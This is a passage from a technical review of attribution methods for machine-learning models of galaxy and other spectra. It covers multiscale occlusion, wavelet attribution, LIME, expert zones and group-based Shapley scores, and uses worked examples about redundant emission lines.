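Each window size gets a weight of one over its variance, so sizes whose scores vary little between baselines count most. Shen and Melchior write that this emphasises the size with the most significant discrepancies, but the formula does something different. Suppose one window size has a score of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has a score of 5 with a standard deviation of 1. The second is much more striking, at five standard deviations above zero compared with one. The weights, however, are 100 for the first and 1 for the second, so the combined score is

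(100 × 0.1 + 1 × 5) / 101 = 0.15.

Weighting by inverse variance almost eliminates the strong result. This weighting is the right way to combine repeated measurements of the same quantity, such as a star's brightness. But a one-pixel window and a 1,024-pixel window measure different things, so a low score from one is no reason to doubt a high score from the other.

High scores will probably also vary more between baselines because they are larger. If the standard deviation is always a fifth of the score, the formula combines scores of 1 and 10 into 1.09, so it would systematically favour low scores.

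Dividing by block length can make the problem much worse. Suppose the total drop is 1 for a one-pixel window, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 10 for a 1,024-pixel window, with a standard deviation of 2. These combine to 1.5. If each drop is first divided by its window's length, the wide window's standard deviation shrinks to 0.002 and its weight grows about a million times. The combined score is then 0.0098, which matches the wide window's own score because the one-pixel result has almost no influence. The pseudocode stops before the combining step, so it doesn't show whether the published map used total drops or drops divided by length.

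In that map, the Hα region had the highest score and the line looked somewhat broader than it is. Shen and Melchior attribute the broadening to the line's significant scores at several window sizes. Those scores may also explain why the line remained visible after the weighting, since an anomaly that appears at only one size is more likely to disappear.

A simple alternative is to divide each score by its standard deviation and report the highest ratio at each pixel, along with the window size that produced it. In the first example, the highest ratio would be 5. With so many scores, some high ratios will occur by chance. If the 10,375 block scores varied like normally distributed noise, about 14 of them would exceed three standard deviations. Maps of ordinary spectra would again show where to set the threshold. Shen and Melchior recommend reporting the map for each window size separately,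 and this is the safest option.

### How far one spectrum can be trusted

Shen and Melchior chose outlier 4 because it has both a broad and a narrow anomaly. They judged the maps by eye, already knowing what the maps should show. The method found both anomalies, which is encouraging, but we can't tell from this result how often the method misses an anomaly or marks a normal region.

A larger test would be easy to set up. Liang and colleagues list nine of the top 200 outliers as having double-peaked lines and name three with misaligned spectrograph arms. Shen and Melchior's published code can produce maps for all 200. Someone who had not seen the labels could try to sort the outliers using only the maps.

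Even then, the labels would be uncertain. In their earlier SDSS paper, Liang and colleagues describe their labels as a best guess at why each object received a low probability. An astronomer may notice the double-peaked line in outlier 4 while the model responds almost entirely to the calibration fault, so a map that matches the astronomer's label is weak evidence about the model.

A more direct test of outlier 4 needs only three extra runs: one replacing the whole faulty arm with plausible values, one replacing the double-peaked lines, and one replacing both. If the spectrum remains an outlier after either repair alone but not after both, each oddity was enough by itself to make it an outlier. If repairing the arm alone makes the spectrum ordinary, the lines were not enough. This is standard occlusion with blocks fitted to the suspected features, so it works only once someone suspects particular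 features, which a multiscale map could suggest.

### Later work with several scales

No one seems to have published an application of Inverse Multiscale Occlusion to other data since 2023. Ortiz and Boquien also explain anomalous spectra, but with a different method and segments of equal width. Researchers in other fields have continued to combine scales, mostly by removing parts of the input.

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* uses square masks 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide and takes a plain average of the three drops. This favors the widest mask, the opposite bias from inverse-variance weighting. If every pixel contributes equally to an additive model, the drops are proportional to the masks' areas (9, 289 and 4,225 pixels). The widest mask then accounts for 93% of the average, and the combined map is nearly the same as the widest mask's map. The study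 also found that attribution maps generally agreed only weakly between networks of different designs, even when the networks predicted equally well. Using several scales does not make an explanation independent of the model, and it shouldn't, because different networks may rely on different parts of an image.

The pathology review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* recommends trying several mask sizes for another reason, to check whether the result is stable. This check is sensible when the signal's width is roughly known. It would be misleading for outlier 4, because the maps differ between sizes when they are working well.

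Another approach begins with large regions and divides only the promising ones, which saves many runs. HiPe, one of the methods compared in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, splits a region if its score is above the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores. One strong anomaly can therefore hide a weaker one. If the region with the calibration fault scored 10, the region with the double-peaked line scored 4 and the lowest score was 0, the midpoint would be 5, and HiPe would never split the region with the line.

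*MorphoSHAP* (2026) replaces fixed windows with shapes found in the image, some nested inside others, and sorts them into eight levels by size. A similar method for spectra could treat each emission line as one unit, however wide it is. The levels would need changing, because the finest one includes every shape that covers less than 1% of the image. In a DESI spectrum, that would be anything up to 77 pixels wide, from a single bad pixel to a moderately broad line.

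Wavelets offer a more systematic way to separate scales, and Shen and Melchior cite them as an inspiration. A wavelet transform rewrites a signal as coefficients, each of which describes a change at one position and one scale. In the simplest version, the pixel values 5, 5, 1 and 1 become an average of 3, a coarse coefficient of 2 (half the difference between the averages of the left and right halves) and two fine coefficients of 0. The values 1, 5, 1 and 1 become an average of 2, a coarse coefficient of 1 and fine coefficients of −2 and 0. The broad step appears only in the coarse coefficient, while the narrow spike appears mainly in a fine one. The average and the coefficients together determine the original pixels exactly.

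Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, introduce the Wavelet Attribution Method, which calculates how fast a model's output changes with each wavelet coefficient instead of each pixel. It shows both where an important structure is and how large it is, and it needs far fewer model runs than occlusion. Adding up the importance at each scale also lets researchers compare models. For example, image classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes relied more on coarse structure than an ordinary classifier did.

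The method might have found the fault that pixel gradients missed in outlier 4. Changing a coarse coefficient changes many pixels together, so its gradient is a sum of pixel gradients, some with their signs reversed. A thousand pixel gradients of size 0.001 add up to 1 if their signs all match after those reversals. But if the model is saturated and the pixel gradients are exactly zero, the wavelet gradients are zero too, while occlusion with a wide enough window can still detect a change.

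The published results for one-dimensional data are mixed. The Wavelet Attribution Method beat four gradient methods in both the insertion and deletion tests on 1,000 photographs. On sound recordings, which are closer to spectra, it had the best insertion score, 0.449 compared with at most 0.274 for the others. But its two versions had deletion scores of 0.252 and 0.260, worse than all four other methods, which scored between 0.047 and 0.201. Kasmi and colleagues describe its deletion performance on audio as equal to that of the other methods, which contradicts their own table.

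*Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu et al., 2020) describes a related method that doesn't require choosing a baseline. The method adds up gradients while gradually blurring the input, so that fine details disappear first and broad structures last. This is a drawback for a galaxy spectrum, because blurring removes a narrow line but leaves most of a broad calibration fault in place until the blur is very wide.

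All of these methods describe structures by their position and width, but some signals have no useful position. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) points out that a regular oscillation extends over a long stretch of a time series but becomes a single peak when the same data are expressed as frequencies. An instrument can produce a similar ripple across a whole spectrum. A contiguous window can remove the ripple only by removing everything else at those wavelengths, while removing just the ripple's frequency would leave the emission lines almost untouched.

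## Shared information in distant parts of the input

Occluding a contiguous window can also fail when a signal consists of a few narrow lines that are far apart and carry the same information. Hiding one line may leave the model's output unchanged, because the model can still use the others. A wider window helps only if it can cover all of them without covering too much of the input between them.

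### Lines that repeat each other

Oxygen atoms that have lost two electrons emit a pair of lines at 4959 and 5007 Å. Both lines start from the same upper energy level, so their brightness ratio hardly varies between galaxies, with the 5007 Å line about three times as bright. In the DESI spectrum of a galaxy at redshift 0.1, the two lines are 66 pixels apart, so a 256-pixel window can cover both but a 64-pixel window cannot.

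The hydrogen lines Hα and Hβ are much further apart, about 2,340 pixels at the same redshift, or 30% of the spectrum. Dust changes their ratio, but a galaxy with a bright Hβ line normally has a bright Hα line too. The oxygen pair lies between them, so any contiguous block that removes both hydrogen lines also removes both oxygen lines. Occluding a single block of any size therefore can't show what a model would do if only the hydrogen lines were missing.

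Suppose a model estimates the brightness of the 5007 Å line in two ways, directly and as three times the brightness of the 4959 Å line, and outputs the larger estimate. It might learn such a rule if one of the lines is often damaged in the training spectra. For a galaxy whose lines have brightnesses of 30 and 10, the scores are:

| Lines replaced by zero | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | – |
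| 5007 Å | 30 | 0 |
| 4959 Å | 30 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 30 |

This is the earlier maximum model with its two inputs 66 pixels apart. A linear model that averaged the two estimates would give each line a score of 15.

Inverse occlusion would identify both lines, as it did in the maximum model, but it can also fail. Astronomers usually trust a redshift only if at least two lines agree on it. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a spectrum contains at least two of Hα, Hβ and the 5007 Å oxygen line, and 0 otherwise. Removing one line from a spectrum with all three leaves the output at 1, and inserting one into a spectrum with none leaves it at 0. Every line therefore scores zero under both occlusion and inverse occlusion.

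Filling the gap with realistic values doesn't help either, because a generative model that used the whole spectrum to fill a gap at 5007 Å would restore the line from its partner line.

### Testing pairs of blocks

The direct remedy is to replace two separate blocks at once. The table shows the number of combinations for a DESI spectrum of 7,781 pixels divided into side-by-side blocks.

| Block size | Blocks | Pairs | Groups of three |
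|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 31 | 465 | 4,495 |
| 64 | 122 | 7,381 | 295,240 |
| 16 | 487 | 118,341 | 19,131,795 |

Testing pairs takes little computing time for a single outlier. Ortiz and Boquien report 0.82 seconds on one processor core for an explanation that by default uses 5,000 altered spectra, each about half as long as DESI's. At that rate, all pairs of 64-pixel blocks would take about 1.2 seconds and all pairs of 16-pixel blocks about 19 seconds. Testing all the 64-pixel pairs for a million spectra would take two weeks.

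Larger groups are the real difficulty. If any one of five lines is enough for the model, removing two, three or four of them changes nothing, and there are about 207 million ways to choose five 64-pixel blocks. A stepwise search is much cheaper:

1. Replace the blocks one after another, without restoring any, until the output falls.
2. Restore the replaced blocks one at a time. If the output recovers, replace that block again. Otherwise leave it restored.

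For 122 blocks this takes at most 244 runs, and only the blocks needed to keep the output low remain replaced. In the five-line case, the search ends with all five lines replaced. For the redshift model, it ends with two of the three replaced, and which two depends on the search order. The search is reliable only if replacing more blocks never raises the output. The first stage may also blank out much of the spectrum, but the final set is usually small, so the effect of replacing it is easier to trust.

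### Hiding random sets of segments

Another approach is to alter many segments at random and estimate each one's effect from the results. LIME, mentioned earlier as a method for images, does this by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's outputs. For a spectrum, it works as follows:

1. Divide the spectrum into segments.
2. Make thousands of copies, each with a random set of segments altered.
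3. Run the original model on every copy.
4. Fit the outputs with g = Σ wᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if segment i is intact and 0 if it is altered. The weight wᵢ is the segment's score.

LIME's fit weights a copy at distance D from the original spectrum in proportion to exp(−D²/σ²), where σ is a setting, so closer copies count more. With a small σ, only the closest copies matter. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) show in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* that LIME then approaches ordinary occlusion, so two interchangeable lines would again score zero. With a large σ, all copies count equally and LIME gives the Banzhaf value, the average effect of adding a feature over all possible sets of the others. In calculations with 10 to 25 features, LIME's default settings came very close to this second case.

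The table compares the methods for three distant lines, each in its own segment. The output is 1 if enough lines are present and 0 otherwise.

| Lines the model needs | Remove one | Insert one | LIME, large σ | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Any two | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| All three | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Random hiding finds the lines in every case, including the one that both removal and insertion miss. But LIME's scores do not show how the lines work together, since a line gets the same score whether one line is enough or all three are necessary. The scores also shrink quickly as the number of interchangeable lines grows. If any one of five lines is enough, a line matters only when the other four are hidden, so its score is 1/16.

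The same random copies contain information about pairs of segments. If each segment is altered in half of 5,000 copies, each pair is altered together in about 1,250. One could add a term zᵢzⱼ to the fitted model for each pair. Its weight would be negative for two segments that can replace each other and positive for two that must both be present to have their full effect. The 77 segments form 2,926 pairs, which is a lot to estimate from 5,000 copies, but the ten segments with the highest scores form only 45. Choosing those ten would require a large σ, because otherwise interchangeable segments might be left out.

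### LIME on Sloan galaxy spectra

Ortiz and Boquien applied LIME to anomalous galaxies in the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. They began with 1,230,784 spectra and kept 728,133 after restricting the redshift range and removing spectra with too many missing values. They corrected for redshift so that each spectral line falls at the same place in every spectrum. They then trained autoencoders on four groups of spectra with different noise levels. They tried eight versions of their reconstruction score, and only 4% of the top 100 anomalies were common to all eight.

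The default explanation alters a segment by multiplying its brightness by 0.9 in each of the 5,000 copies. This keeps the altered spectra realistic but removes very little information. If a model needs two of three bright lines, dimming all three by 10% leaves them easily visible, so every score is zero no matter how many segments are altered together. The method therefore measures sensitivity to small changes, more like a gradient than like occlusion.

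In four examples, the highest scores fell where an astronomer would expect them. One galaxy had emission lines about 20 times as bright as the surrounding spectrum, and the scores peaked at its oxygen and hydrogen lines. Another spectrum had a noisy long-wavelength end, and the scores were concentrated there.

Ortiz and Boquien then grouped 1,818 anomalies by their explanations. They describe these as the top 1%, but the number matches 1% of the least noisy quarter of the sample, not of all 728,133 spectra. They discarded the signs of the scores, scaled each explanation to the same length, and sorted them into seven clusters:

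- Two clusters, with 441 spectra, mostly contained data faults.
- Two clusters, with 133 spectra, had a partly missing 5007 Å oxygen line.
- Three clusters, with 1,244 spectra, contained galaxies with strong emission lines. They differed in which lines scored highest and in the chemical composition and radiation that their line ratios suggest.

The missing oxygen line is an example of information shared between distant parts of the input. Ortiz and Boquien masked a narrow band around a bright night-sky line before correcting for redshift. In galaxies at redshifts near 0.11, the 5007 Å oxygen line falls in or next to that band, while its partner at 4959 Å usually falls outside it. The autoencoder can probably predict a bright 5007 Å line from the partner and the hydrogen lines, so the gap produces a large error. LIME correctly marks the gap. But replacing the normal 4959 Å line might also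 lower the anomaly score, by making the autoencoder predict a fainter line at 5007 Å.

Ortiz and Boquien conclude that different line ratios drive the anomaly scores in the last three clusters. The ratios do differ between the clusters, but LIME's scores cannot show that the model uses them, because a ratio depends on two lines jointly and the linear fit gives each segment a separate weight. High scores at Hα and Hβ could equally mean that the model responds to the brightness of each line separately.

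They also tested the settings, mostly on single spectra. Multiplying the brightness by 0.6, 0.9 or 1.2 gave similar maps. Replacing segments with a constant gave similar results only when the constant was 1, the spectrum's median after scaling. Constants of 0.8 and 1.2 produced false scores between the lines. Replacing each segment with its own average made sharp lines stand out, but it also highlighted a gap caused by missing data.

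The number of segments mattered more. The scores covered broad regions with 11 segments and were noisy with 943. When the segments were fitted to the shape of the spectrum, 54 gave a clear map and 1,058 a very noisy one. The noise may come partly from too few copies. Ortiz and Boquien kept the other settings at their defaults, which left only about five copies per score with 943 segments. In a separate test with 77 segments, the scores were unreliable with 100 copies and stable with 5,000.

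The segments also determine whether the oxygen lines count as one signal or two. The lines are about 48 points apart in these spectra, so they always fall into different segments when there are 111 segments of 34 points each, but usually share one when there are 11 segments of 343 points each. LIME assumes that the effects of its segments roughly add up, and this assumption fails if a boundary separates two interchangeable lines.

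### Zones chosen by experts

Someone who knows the physics can choose the segments. Ribeiro, Melquiades and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Model Explainer*, do this for X-ray and gamma-ray spectra of samples such as soil, milk and banknotes. In X-ray fluorescence, X-rays hit a sample and each element in it emits at its own energies. The method, called SMX, explains a classifier's behaviour over a whole dataset:

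1. Experts divide the spectrum into zones, such as one around calcium's main line.
2. SMX summarises each zone by its first principal component, the pattern that accounts for most of the variation within it.
3. It forms rules from this summary, such as "the calcium zone is above this value", using four thresholds per zone.
4. For the samples that satisfy a rule, it replaces the whole zone by its median values in the training data and records the average change in the output, divided by the number of points in the zone.
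5. It repeats this on ten random subsets of the data and combines the resulting rankings.
6. It converts each threshold back into a piece of spectrum that a user can compare with a measurement.

Step 4 is block-wise occlusion with blocks of different sizes, so a zone can still seem unimportant if another zone carries the same information. Many elements emit a strong Kα line and a weaker Kβ line at a higher energy. For calcium and iron, SMX puts the two lines in separate zones and never replaces them together. In a test on soil fertility, calcium's Kα line ranked first and its Kβ line ninth. That model was linear, so it could not rely more on one line when the other was replaced, but a nonlinear model might.

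Ribeiro and colleagues tested SMX on eight real datasets with 50 to 407 samples and 9 to 22 zones each, using three kinds of classifier. To check the rankings, they replaced the top-ranked zones with zeros, one after another, and measured the change in output. They compared SMX with SHAP (a common way of estimating Shapley values), permutation importance and a traditional score for linear models. Six of the seven comparisons showed no significant difference, and SHAP did better in the seventh, on neural networks. Ribeiro and colleagues call this equivalence, but eight datasets are too few to rule out moderate differences.

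For two of the three classifiers, SMX agreed better than SHAP with experts' lists of plausible zones. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this partly reflects the quality of the zones, which experts also chose.

Their synthetic data happen to include two distant peaks that carry overlapping information. Two classes differ strongly in the height of the first peak and less strongly in the height of the second. The second peak has an average height of 2.0 in one class and 0.8 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both, so about 98% of samples could be classified correctly from its height alone. Yet for one nonlinear classifier, the second peak's highest score was 0.14, compared with 13.0 for the first. Part of the gap comes from how SMX turns rankings into scores. The rest could mean that the classifier does not use the second peak, or that it does not need it while the first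 is intact. Replacing both peaks together would help distinguish these two explanations.

Expert zones depend on experts knowing where the signals are and which belong together. An unexpected signal may be split between zones or diluted in a wide one. The method could easily be extended to let a zone include several separate ranges, such as both calcium lines or the whole hydrogen series, without requiring more runs. But removing all the hydrogen lines would still have no effect if the model could get the same information from the oxygen lines.

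### Dividing credit among groups

Shapley values can also be calculated for groups of features. *groupShapley* (2021) replaces the single features in the Shapley formula with groups, which keeps the usual properties and takes little computation if there are few groups. An exact calculation needs 4,096 model runs for twelve groups and about a million for twenty.

For the model that takes the larger of two estimates, each oxygen line gets 15, half of the 30, if the lines are separate groups. A single group containing both lines gets 30.

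Reporting combined scores can also make it easier to see a signal that is spread across many features. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) notes that a set of highly correlated features may be missing from a list of the ten most important ones, and suggests clustering such features and reporting a combined value.

Adding up the scores of separate features can give a different total from scoring those features as a group. Suppose the model can also estimate the oxygen brightness from Hα, and all three estimates are 30. If the three lines are scored separately, each gets 10, so the two oxygen lines total 20. If the oxygen lines are grouped first, the group and Hα each get 15. Grouping raises Hα's score from 10 to 15, although the model and the spectrum have not changed. *groupShapley* proves that the two procedures agree under certain conditions, which this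 example evidently does not meet.

Grouping features badly can also give credit to the wrong feature. If one group contains the 5007 Å line and another contains the 4959 Å line and a long stretch of empty spectrum, the second group still gets 15, so a reader could easily conclude that the empty stretch matters.

Grouping by correlation assumes that the model uses features together if they vary together. In galaxy spectra, a few latent variables affect thousands of pixels, so a low correlation threshold could put most of the spectrum into one group. Grouping by correlation would also separate two independent features that matter only in combination, like the two coins in the earlier example.

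### Groups learned by a model

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to learn the groups. It adds two components to a trained model, which stays unchanged. The first chooses up to 20 groups for each input. Each group contains 20% of the features, which need not be neighbours. The original model makes a prediction from each group with all other features masked. The second component assigns each group a weight, and the final output is the weighted sum of the predictions.

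Weiqiu You and colleagues justify scoring groups of features with a theorem about how well scores can predict the effects of removal. They remove every possible set of features from an input to a target function and add up the differences between the actual drops in the function's output and the drops predicted from the scores. The predicted drop includes a group's full score if any of its features is removed.

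The simplest case is the earlier product model, x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where removing either feature or both lowers the output by 1. The ablation scores are 1 and 1, which sum to 2 for the pair and so overestimate its effect by 1. The Shapley values are ½ and ½, which sum to the correct effect for the pair but underestimate each single removal by ½. Both methods have a total error of 1, and no other pair of scores has a lower one. A single group containing both features, with a score of 1, has no error.

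For a product of all d features, any set of single-feature scores has a total removal error above a certain bound. You et al. prove a similar bound for adding features to a baseline when the target is the sum of two overlapping products. Scoring groups of features instead can bring the error to zero for both removing and adding features, and a polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups.

You et al. describe the features in these theorems as correlated, but the target function multiplies the features together, which is an interaction rather than a correlation. For the sum x₁ + x₂, single-feature scores are perfect even if the two features are always equal, so the theorems don't show that correlated features must be scored in groups.

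The bound applies to how well one fixed set of scores predicts the effect of removing features from one input. It does not limit how accurately a network with one term per feature can predict. Each term's coefficient may depend on the whole input in the definition by You and colleagues, so such a network could still output the right value.

They also conjecture that the total error grows exponentially with the number of features, d, based on calculations for up to 20 features. But the total is summed over 2^d sets, so it can grow quickly even if the typical error per set does not. For 20 features, their fitted totals give an average error per set of about 0.18 for removal and 0.0002 for insertion.

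Scoring two interchangeable lines with zero removal error requires three overlapping groups. If the model outputs 1 when either oxygen line is present, each line alone gets a score of 1 and the pair gets a score of −1. A single group containing both lines predicts a drop of 1 when only one line is removed, although the actual drop is 0. Its total removal error is 2, worse than the error of 1 from giving each line a score of zero.

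On photographs, the Sum-of-Parts model had an error rate of 26.7%, the lowest of the 15 methods that predict from selected parts of the image. The original classifier had an error rate of 9.7%. The learned groups also matched object outlines best. The groups account exactly for the Sum-of-Parts model's output, but that model makes almost three times as many mistakes as the original classifier, so the groups are weaker evidence about the original.

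A second test used simulated maps of matter in the universe, from which a network estimates the average density of matter and how unevenly it is distributed. The mean squared error was 0.025, compared with 0.009 for the original network. Regions of below-average density, called voids, contributed an average of 50.7% to the density estimate, and dense clusters contributed 34.0%. For the unevenness estimate, the shares were 41.5% and 28.5%. Voids are scattered across the map, so groups that can combine distant regions suit them well. But voids also cover much more of the map than clusters, which may explain part of their larger share.

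Learned groups can still leave out redundant information. If a network can make the same prediction from either oxygen line, its output is the same for a group with only the 5007 Å line, only the 4959 Å line, or both. Training therefore doesn't favor the complete group, and the explanation may show one line and omit the other. Replacing the displayed line and running the original model would reveal the omission, because the output would stay the same.
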